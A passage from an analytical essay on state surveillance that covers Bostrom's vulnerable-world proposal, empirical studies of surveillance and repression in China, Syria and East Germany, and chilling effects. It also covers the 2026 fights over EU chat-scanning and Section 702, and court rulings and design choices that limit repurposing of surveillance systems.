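Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be needed to stop people from using a new weapon. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. Encryption would offer no protection, because the cameras would record what people typed. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Instructions for a new weapon could spread within days, but the system would take years to build, so it would have to exist before anyone needed it, perhaps in standby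 mode.

He acknowledges that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". He suggests that designers could reduce this risk by requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system operates, and by showing each official only the information they need. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a worse one begun in a panic. He calls all this a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and leaves the overall verdict open.

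Errors would be a serious problem. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system catches 90 per cent of them, that ratio allows it to wrongly jail no more than about one innocent person in 11,000. The message scanner in the earlier example wrongly flagged one legal message in 1,000, and most people send many messages, so officers would have to clear nearly everyone such software flagged.

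Critics have also questioned the premise. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson said he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he feared that unlikely but extreme scenarios lead to bad policy. *Democratising Risk* calls a related problem "response risk", the danger that remedies for extreme threats do more harm than good.

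Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to Bostrom's "uncritical embrace of security logics" and fear that a global elite would decide what counted as a threat to humanity. "Uncritical" is a little harsh, since Bostrom says he is leaving most of the objections aside. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends him on similar grounds. But Hobson and Corry's question about who decides still needs an answer, because requiring several bodies to agree protects nobody if the same people control them all.

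Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that harsh surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how many real people repression radicalises. But if the effect is large, a repressive system would have to get better at catching plotters to keep pace with the ones it produced. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could identify the most dangerous ones before anyone developed them.

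For the monitoring of private speech, much depends on whether Bostrom is right about pre-emption. A restrained system might satisfy a frightened public and so keep out a cruder one, or it might become the foundation for the cruder one, as Volokh's argument about costs would predict. The known cases fit Volokh's prediction better. The NSA ran its watch list of protesters mostly on links it was already monitoring, and the Swedish government used a narrow law to justify a broad one. But cases in which a restrained system kept out a worse one would be hard to find in the historical record.

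Bostrom thinks it might be wise to start with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories and checking biotech suppliers' customers. These would cover only some of the scenarios that worry him, but would put far fewer people under surveillance.

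## Does better surveillance strengthen authoritarian rule?

The harm a repurposed monitoring system could do depends on how much it would help a government silence its critics. Researchers have tried to measure this, mostly in dictatorships. The main difficulty is that governments watch most closely where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might wrongly suggest that cameras cause protests. The best studies therefore use differences in surveillance or protest that arose for unrelated reasons.

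### Facial recognition and protests in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied what happened when Chinese police bought facial-recognition software. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020 and matched them by place with 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

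The researchers used the weather to test whether the software worked. Some conditions make unrest more likely, at least on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and the weather does not depend on what the police have bought. The same conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by more than half, but cameras alone had no detectable effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just due to some places being better run.

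Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, and police forces that bought a lot of software may also have changed their methods in ways the contracts don't show. The estimate is also imprecise, since in its basic version the data fit anything from almost no effect to twice the reported one. Censorship could make some places look calmer than they were. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated news of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, are very similar.

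The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled, so repression in China may have helped to pay for software that other governments could buy. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

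### Spending on police and welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) starts from the premise that dictators can't tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble, because people hide their opposition. Dictators therefore spend money on welfare and public services to win general goodwill. Better surveillance should let them arrest the committed few and spend less on everyone else.

China's Golden Shield project offered a way to test this. Its first phase linked police databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to software that searched online forums for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished this phase by 2005. Xu compared changes in county budgets between those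 prefectures and the rest. Security spending rose by 4 to 12 per cent more in the early group, depending on the statistical method.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu used a database kept by a US congressional commission to count 4,531 political detentions across China between 2006 and 2017. The average county had 0.13 detentions a year, and the cameras added about 0.1. That nearly doubles the rate, but it amounts to one more detention per county per decade, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties.

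Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early. Xu calculates that the shortfall, including education, was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so the police budget alone can't explain it. The education shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance, but without it the total is still about 40 per cent larger than the extra security spending.

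Xu identified the early prefectures from ministry awards for excellent police work, and the forces that won them may have differed from others in ways that affected their budgets. Spending in the early prefectures had previously followed a similar path to spending elsewhere, which is reassuring, but the data cover only two years afterwards. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and the detention database relies on human-rights groups, which can't know about every case.

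### Internet access and killings in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, the government controlled access to the internet and sometimes cut it off. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) argues that leaving people online gave the government intelligence about whom to target. Cutting them off made it harder for the opposition to organise, but also left the government with less information about individuals.

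Gohdes used machine learning to classify more than 60,000 records of state killings as targeted or untargeted. Higher internet access was consistently associated with a larger share of targeted killings. In an early version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about a quarter of killings were targeted where people had full internet access. Her thesis, *Repression in the digital age*, also links shutdowns to significantly more state violence, especially where opposition groups were challenging government forces.

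The evidence is less direct than in the Chinese studies. Gohdes measured internet access, not surveillance, and the government may have based its shutdowns and its attacks on the same military plans. Activists with internet access may also have recorded deaths in more detail, making it easier to recognise a killing as targeted. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, said the agency had accidentally caused a large outage in late 2012, but Gohdes told EFF that leaving it out did not change her results on shutdowns.

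If her interpretation is right, surveillance changed whom the government killed but did not necessarily increase the number of deaths. A government that can find its opponents may spare some bystanders while making opposition far more dangerous.

### Stasi informers and trust

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, examined how the Stasi's informers affected East Germans after reunification. Berlin decided almost all policy for East Germany's districts, but each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had the same laws but different numbers of informers.

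The Stasi might still have recruited more informers in a particularly rebellious county. The researchers therefore predicted the number in each county from the average in the other counties of its district. This isolates differences that came from the district office's general approach.

An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, equal to more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations after reunification. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in more heavily watched counties were less likely to intend to vote and less likely to be self-employed. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, and lower education seems to explain much of the loss of income.

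These estimates include the effects of whatever else a zealous Stasi office did, such as harassing people and damaging their careers, so they do not isolate the effect of being watched. They also do not show that informers kept the government in power. East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks in history, and its rulers still lost control in 1989, once the Soviet Union would no longer prop them up.

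Software may do less damage to trust than informers did, because no friend or colleague has to betray anyone. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, tested this in a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce the government's legitimacy or people's trust in one another. The students may not have answered frankly, but if the result is right, digital surveillance lets a ruler deter much of the same participation while causing less resentment.

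### Do people censor themselves?

The best-known test of the chilling effect compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents about the NSA. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney collected monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

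Wars in Gaza had greatly increased views of the article on Hamas in two of those months, so Penney repeated the analysis without it. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by just under 25 per cent in June 2013. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month, then began to fall by about 26,000 a month. But traffic to English Wikipedia overall also dropped by about 15 per cent that June, so the disclosures could account for only about 10 percentage points of the drop.

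Penney then compared traffic to the 30 most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles with traffic to articles about subjects such as US security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. In one calculation, traffic fell by 26 per cent for the terrorism articles and 19 per cent for the security articles. In another, which corrected for the link between one month's traffic and the next, the drops were 25 and 7 per cent. The drop for the security articles was not statistically significant in either calculation. But the difference between the two groups' drops, which might represent fear, ranges from 7 to 18 percentage points, so its size is quite uncertain.

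The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that the data cover only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift would produce a gradual decline, so it casts more doubt on the long-term trend than on the sudden drop. Penney's analysis later became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. The *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), by a statistician working for the government, calls Penney's model "deeply flawed". It objects to Penney's particular methods and data, but not to before-and-after studies in general.

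Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is higher than their answers to his other privacy questions, but slightly on the unlikely side.

Other studies of the same disclosures suggest a real but modest effect. According to Penney, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, in data ending in December 2013. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people changed their behaviour but soon went back to normal. An earlier experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing publicity made people conform, though its participants had partly chosen their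 own exposure.

Chatbot users have more to withhold than people looking up an article, because a conversation may reveal an illness, a grudge or a plan, while a search reveals an interest in a topic. But people who treat a chatbot as a diary may forget that others could read it. An AI company could measure the chilling effect with data it already holds, for example by comparing how often users discussed anger, suicidal thoughts or politics before and after the publicity about the Florida arrest of September 2026, with cooking as a control. It would need only totals, not names. The hardest part would be distinguishing users who were censoring themselves from those who had moved to another service, a problem that also affects the Google study.

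A chilling effect could also reduce the benefits of monitoring. Someone planning an attack has more reason to keep quiet than someone who is merely angry, so publicity about arrests may drive away the users the software is meant to find.

### Can surveillance mislead rulers?

Surveillance may leave a government less well informed if frightened people hide their opinions. Xu accepts that arrests could have this effect in the long run. By 2017, the pilot counties in the study of street cameras were detaining no more people than other counties. The police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from the system. Xu's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

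Suppose that 30 per cent of people in one province oppose the government, but fear keeps nine-tenths of them quiet. In another province 10 per cent oppose it, and all of them say so. Software that reads what people write will find opposition among 3 per cent of people in the first province and 10 per cent in the second. The government will send its police to the second province and may be taken by surprise in the first, where opposition is three times as common.

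Censorship can make this worse. If censors have deleted complaints about a local official, a model trained on the remaining posts will tend to describe him as popular. A ruler who asks it to summarize public opinion may get a fluent but wrong answer. Collecting more posts would not help, because the censors would have removed the complaints from those too.

Surveillance intimidates people only if they know about it, but they speak most honestly if they don't, which limits how much a ruler can get from one tool. Xu expects governments to publicise a few arrests as a warning and conceal the rest, which gets them some intimidation and some honest information. Secret monitoring of private messages would give them more honest information, because people would still think they were speaking in confidence. The argument that surveillance misleads rulers therefore applies better to public posts and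 well-known systems than to covert reading of private speech.

A badly informed ruler may be no safer for the public. In Gohdes's account, the Syrian government killed less selectively when it had less information. China's rulers may have ways besides surveillance to find out what people think. Beraja and colleagues cite the argument that news of local unrest helps the central government learn what local officials would rather hide.

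### From dictatorships to democracies, and from cameras to messages

Most of the evidence concerns things other than private speech.

| Study | What the state watched | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Faces in public places | Police purchases, unrest and new software |
| Xu, on the Golden Shield | Travel, online forums and streets | Budgets, public services and detentions |
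| Gohdes | Online communication, inferred from internet access | Targeted and untargeted killings |
| Lichter and colleagues | Everyday conversations, through informers | Trust, income and work after reunification |
| Penney | Phone and internet use | Visits to Wikipedia articles |

The step from surveillance to arrest applies least well to democracies. About 82 per cent of the detentions in Xu's data were for political offences such as association, speech and spreading information, most of which are lawful in a democracy. Police in a democracy could use the same software to identify the same people, but they would need other grounds to detain them. Xu limits the theory mainly to stable dictatorships without large oil or mineral revenues, and contrasts their growing surveillance with events in the United States, where Congress restricted the NSA's collection of phone records in 2015, two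 years after Snowden's disclosures.

But an elected government can punish people without arresting them. In 2004 the Venezuelan government of Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them to officials in an easy-to-use program. Xu cites research that found the earnings of identified opponents fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Venezuela's institutions were already weakening, so the case is better evidence about declining democracies than healthy ones. The voters had also openly signed against Chávez, whereas AI monitoring could produce a similar list from private remarks.

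The finding that police buy more surveillance tools after unrest probably carries over better to democracies. Police chiefs there also come under pressure after riots, and companies everywhere are keen to sell to them.

Monitoring messages could be a more powerful form of surveillance than cameras. A camera identifies people at a protest, but messages can show who is thinking of going and who invited them, so the police have time to act beforehand. The finding that cameras had no detectable effect without facial recognition suggests that a large store of messages may also be of limited use until software can read it.

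On the other hand, people may resist having their messages read more than they resist cameras. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, asked more than 2,000 people in China about increasingly intrusive forms of digital control, starting with cameras in public areas. They argue that people weigh the benefits against the risks, and that knowing the state wants to control them affects what they will accept. People can also avoid message monitoring, by switching to encrypted services or not writing things down, more easily than they can hide their faces from cameras.

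None of the five studies in the table measured whether surveillance kept a government in power longer, or what happened when AI read people's private messages. Xu could study the Golden Shield because the police completed it at different times in different places and yearbooks recorded county budgets. A government that secretly used AI to read private messages would be unlikely to publish where and when it started, so researchers might have to wait for a leak or a change of government.

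## Which legal limits on surveillance have held?

We can tell whether a legal limit on surveillance works only when a government wants to exceed it. Most limits have never been tested this way, but some have. In 2026, two temporary surveillance laws, one European and one American, expired ten weeks apart.

### The EU's temporary law on scanning messages

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to win the argument again each time. The EU put one in its law on scanning private messages. Technology companies had long searched messages for child-abuse images, but in December 2020 a change in EU telecoms law extended phone-call confidentiality rules to email and messaging apps, which made those searches illegal. In 2021 the EU adopted an exception that allowed but did not require companies to scan. Legislators made it temporary because the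 proposal was controversial, according to *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog that opposes the scanning.

The best evidence for the exception comes from the months before it took effect, when Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. NCMEC, the American clearing house, said its reports concerning the EU fell by 58 per cent in 18 weeks. Reports are only a rough measure of how many children are protected, but a drop of that size suggests that nobody else was finding most of the material.

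The exception was due to end in August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026 because the permanent law meant to replace it was not ready. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed that law in May 2022. The original draft would also have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, through client-side scanning. Parliament rejected this, and after years of negotiation so did the national governments (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Opponents call the temporary law "Chat Control 1.0" and the permanent one "Chat Control 2.0".

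The Commission then asked for a second extension, which Parliament refused in a close vote on 26 March 2026. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with later updates, quotes the former MEP Patrick Breyer, who reported that Parliament had first rejected the automated assessment of unknown content by a majority of one. The exception expired a week later, as its sunset clause required.

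### Why 314 votes could not beat 276

National governments brought the text back through the Council of the EU, adopting a position on 2 July that was intended to close the legal gap (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Προς κάλυψη νομικού κενού στην ΕΕ κατά της διαδικτυακής σεξουαλικής κακοποίησης παιδιών*). They argued that minors needed protection while negotiations on the long-term law continued. According to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that campaigned against the law, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had encouraged the governments to continue.

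This sent the text to a second reading. Normally a proposal fails if more members vote against it than for it, but at second reading the governments' text becomes law unless more than half of all members, present or not, vote to reject or amend it. Blocking or changing the text therefore took 360 votes. Metsola's group, the centre-right European People's Party, also used an urgency procedure to skip the civil-liberties committee and hold the vote on 9 July, in the last sitting before the summer break. EDRi counted 112 members who did not vote, which in effect supported the law.

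| Proposal on 9 July 2026 | For | Against | Result with 360 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the law | 314 | 276 | Failed |
| Limit scanning to specific suspects | 322 | 255 | Failed |
| Ban scanning for new abuse images | 345 | 237 | Failed |
| Ban scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed |

At second reading, opponents of renewal needed an absolute majority, on a day when a seventh of the members were away. This followed the rules, since the EU's treaties set the same threshold for every ordinary law, partly so that a chance majority cannot undo a compromise at a late stage. But a sunset clause protects people by making renewal harder than letting a law expire, and the second reading made blocking renewal harder than allowing it.

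Two amendments did reach 360 votes. They exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the law and rule out client-side scanning. The Commission and the governments accepted them, and the law adopted by the governments on 23 July exempts apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). The law applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028, so the temporary exception will end almost seven years after it began, with one gap of about four months.

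According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), companies that scan will have to publish their match counts and error rates from 1 February 2027. The Commission's overall evaluation is due in February 2028, about two months before the law expires, which is too late to have much influence on whether to renew it.

### The permanent law

Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) describes the dispute over the permanent law as a choice between letting services voluntarily scan all their users and requiring them to scan suspects. Parliament's negotiators want searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The digest *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable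 of 18 November that sets out their positions.

The governments have a serious case. A search limited to known images will miss unlisted ones, which may show a child who is still being abused. A search limited to suspects requires the police to have a suspect already, and they often find suspects through scanning. The Commission adds that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching throughout the EU. Spain's representative pointed out that a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, but this example is weaker because an outside group could find them without anyone reading private messages.

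Child-protection groups mostly want a quick agreement. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, that children's safety online would be at risk without one (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The Children's Rights Alliance has asked Ireland for lasting protections that also respect privacy (Murphy, 2026, *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*). Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

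*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) notes that by late November negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. Then a document leaked in which Ireland proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Parliament had won that protection with an absolute majority less than five months earlier. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports the German Bar Association's warning that dropping it could open the way to client-side scanning.

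Ambassadors of the member states met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Reuter reported no decision that afternoon and called an agreement at the talks on 8 December far from certain. Alexandersson cites an unnamed source in Brussels who says the governments might abandon the permanent law if they could make the voluntary exception permanent instead. This is weak evidence, but the outcome would suit governments that want broad scanning, since scanning could continue without an expiry date. If the talks fail, the temporary law still runs until April 2028.

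### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702, the US law on collecting foreigners' communications, also has a sunset clause. Congress passed the law in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with a few short extensions. Officials have always had a strong argument for renewal. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the law (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

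The renewal deadlines gave critics some influence. After the revelations about the FBI's improper searches, Congress renewed the law in 2024 for only two years and added new limits on searches. In 2026 it could not agree on a renewal. Attempts to extend the law temporarily failed amid opposition from both parties (ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026)), and it lapsed on 12 June.

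The lapse changed little at first, because companies still had to hand over messages until the supervising court's current one-year approval ended. Some lawmakers feared that a company might go to court and stop co-operating in the meantime, though people on both sides of the debate expected such a challenge to fail. This arrangement protects intelligence agencies from a sudden loss of access, but to critics it means that a power can continue for months after Congress refuses to renew it.

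Supporters tried again in the weeks after the November elections, when two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, pushed for renewal before the new Congress took office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The plan was to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes; the incoming Democratic majority would probably have insisted on reforms (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

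Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. Five years later, Congress had still not revived it. By the time it lapsed, the bulk collection had ended and the section mattered much less to the agencies, which probably explains why nobody fought harder to renew it.

### The German census ruling

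Purpose limitation has its strongest legal form in Germany, as a result of a dispute over a census that West Germany planned for April 1983. The census law allowed municipalities to use people's answers to correct their population registers, and let officials pass individual answers to other authorities. After widespread protests, the Federal Constitutional Court halted the census two weeks before it was due to start. That December, the court struck down the provisions on sharing but allowed the census itself.

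West Germany's constitutional court reasoned that a computer can combine any fact with any other, so no personal data are trivial once they are processed automatically. People who cannot tell what the state knows about them may stay away from protests or citizens' groups, which harms democracy as well as the individual. The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personality. Legislators must therefore define precisely what the state will use personal data for, and the state may not stockpile identifiable data for undecided purposes. West Germany held its census in 1987 under a revised law.

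In 2016 the court set a test for reusing police data. Police may use information obtained by intrusive means, such as bugging a home, for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect it for that purpose by equally intrusive means. This bars the usual form of function creep, in which officials get data under a generous rule and then use it where a stricter rule applies.

The right has also limited how the police use software. In February 2023 the court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and search them automatically. Hesse did this with a program from the American company Palantir. The judges accepted that such analysis can help prevent serious crimes, but found that both laws set too low a threshold for using it. Within months Hesse passed a tighter law that restricted how the police could use the program but let them keep it.

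### Exceptions for security in European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made purpose limitation binding on companies and most public bodies. It does not apply to national security, which the EU's treaties leave to member states. A separate directive covers the police and lets them reuse data for another policing purpose if a law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. A parliament can also pass a law that overrides purpose limitation to protect public security or investigate crime, if the override is necessary and proportionate.

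These exceptions cover the state's most dangerous uses of data, although most people would want some exception of this kind, at least for murder inquiries. Because of them, purpose limitation restrains officials who act on their own initiative much better than it restrains a parliamentary majority. It still protects data better than a promise does. Ordinary criminal procedure overrode Singapore's assurance about contact-tracing data, while German prosecutors who used similar data had to apologise because a statute forbade it.

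The GDPR is probably the main European safeguard for chatbot conversations. The message-scanning laws deal with services that carry messages between people, and a chatbot conversation involves only one person. A company that monitors chats for threats would normally need a legal basis to reuse them for something else, but a government that wanted the chats could create that basis by passing a law.

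### The data-retention rulings

In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU required phone and internet companies to store everyone's metadata for six months to two years. Governments argued that the police cannot know in advance whose records they will need, because in a murder case, the victim and the killer have already made their calls by the time someone reports the crime.

In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges objected that it covered the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no adequate limits on who could see the data. Britain responded within months with an emergency law to keep its own system going. That law expired on schedule in 2016, but Parliament replaced it with a permanent and broader one.

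In December 2016 the Court extended its reasoning to national laws. It held that a state may not order the general and indiscriminate storage of metadata to fight crime, and that officials normally need approval from a court or an independent body before they look at the data companies have stored. In 2022 the Court applied this to Germany's retention law, which German authorities had already stopped enforcing.

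Governments kept pressing the Court, and it relaxed some of its limits. In October 2020 it accepted general retention when a state faces a serious, genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, provided that the order has a time limit and a court or independent body can review it. France's highest administrative court found in 2021 that the country faced such a threat. That October the prime minister ordered companies to store everyone's connection data for a year, and he and his successors have renewed the order since. Annual renewal by decree makes this emergency exception close to a permanent power. In 2024 the Court also allowed general storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for investigating ordinary offences such as copyright infringement, if the system prevents officials from building profiles.

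The rulings did not free many criminals. Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect convicted of murder partly on the basis of retained phone records, won a ruling from the Court of Justice in 2022 that confirmed the ban on general retention, but the Irish courts upheld his conviction. So judges can enforce the limit on future collection without throwing out every past case, which addresses one of the police's main fears.

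EU law also prohibits member states from imposing a general duty on online services to monitor what users send or store. The ban does not prevent companies from choosing to monitor, so much of the dispute over scanning concerns the word "voluntary". Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would not survive in court. The retention rulings partly support her, since the content of messages is more sensitive than metadata. But those rulings concerned storage that states had ordered, and defenders of scanning will answer that the companies act freely. The German Bar Association rejects that defence, arguing that mass surveillance without suspicion is incompatible with the rule of law even if providers volunteer for it.

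### Podchasov v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, has gone furthest in protecting encryption. In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" without a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for everyone. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered the authorities to block the service. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the FSB's order in the Russian courts and lost.

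In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to private life. The court objected to the blanket storage of everyone's messages, the security services' direct access to them, and the duty to decrypt them. The government had an understandable aim, and its decryption demand named only six people. The judges accepted that encryption can help criminals, but found that a backdoor could not be confined to suspects. It would expose all users to routine surveillance, and criminal hackers could use it too. The judges also pointed to other methods of investigation, such as searching devices that the police have seized.

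The judgment had no practical effect in Russia. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, had expelled the country in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and a Russian law adopted that June required officials to disregard the court's later judgments. The court had jurisdiction only because the events happened before Russia's membership of the convention ended. The ruling matters more in the 46 remaining member states, where opponents of compulsory decryption can cite it as a precedent. None of those states has yet faced a case in Strasbourg over a demand quite like Russia's, so nobody knows how a government that respects the court would respond if it lost.

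### The US oversight board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to check whether counter-terrorism programmes respected people's rights. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party, and members can read classified files. In January 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a proper legal basis and had not made a concrete difference in any terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. In July 2014 the board described Section 702 as valuable and broadly lawful, which made it hard for the agencies to dismiss the board as a reflexive opponent.

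President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, after they ignored a request to resign. That left one Republican, and the board needs three members to make decisions. Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. In May, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful, reasoning that members could not give independent advice about the executive branch if the president could remove them for it. An appeals court suspended that ruling in July, which kept Felten and LeBlanc out of office while the case continued.

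The administration's argument has some merit, because voters elect the president, and officials he cannot remove don't answer to anyone the voters chose. But it is strongest for agencies that make rules and impose fines, and weaker for this board, which could only investigate, advise and publish.

The board was fragile before Trump returned to office. It had no members between 2008 and 2012, under presidents of both parties, and too few to act from early 2017 until late 2018. A president who dislikes its reports can greatly weaken it just by leaving seats empty.

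Internal oversight also weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but declined to reinstate the inspectors. In May 2025 the FBI closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which had helped to check how staff searched Section 702 data, and moved the work to another division. The court that supervises Section 702 was harder to disable because its members are federal judges with life tenure. It kept reviewing the programme and found the agencies using search tools outside the normal controls.

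### What a government needs to do to escape each limit

| Limit | What a determined government needs |
|---|---|
| Official promise | A new announcement |
| Oversight board | Dismissals or empty seats |
| Purpose limitation in an ordinary law | A majority in parliament |
| Sunset clause | A majority in parliament, or a procedure that does not require one |
| International court | A willingness to ignore the judgment |
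| Constitutional right | A constitutional amendment or compliant judges |

Promises and oversight boards depend most on the goodwill of the government they restrain, because the executive can usually remove them on its own. International judgments depend on that goodwill almost as much, since the courts have no police force, although a government that ignores a judgment may damage its relations with other countries. Ordinary laws protect people from officials but not from a party that controls both the executive and parliament.

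Sunset clauses depend on legislators being willing to let a power expire. Legislators in Washington in June 2026 and in the European Parliament that March were willing, although in both cases the government wanted the power to continue. The main advantage of a sunset clause is that it may be easier to assemble a majority to let a power lapse than to repeal a law. Its weakness is that a government can try again after a defeat and needs to succeed only once in each round.

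Constitutional courts have the best record of upholding limits on surveillance, but they depend on judges whom the government cannot replace at will. Poland's governing party took control of the country's constitutional court after 2015, years before prosecutors there began to examine how the state had used the Pegasus spyware. To guard against a similar takeover, German legislators amended their constitution in December 2024 to fix the number of judges on their own constitutional court and the length of their terms. A simple majority could previously have changed either, but doing so now takes two-thirds of each chamber.

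## Can technical design prevent repurposing?

A constitutional court can strike down a surveillance law, but a government that doesn't respect judges won't obey the ruling. Engineers can sometimes build a system that cannot do what a later government might want. More often, the design makes misuse visible but doesn't prevent it, and somebody can usually switch the protection off.

### Collecting less and deleting early

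A government cannot seize records that nobody made. In 2016 a US grand jury demanded the messaging service Signal's records on two phone numbers. Only one belonged to a Signal user, and Signal could provide just the time that person had registered and the last day they had connected. Contact-tracing apps that kept contact lists on people's own phones protected users in the same way.

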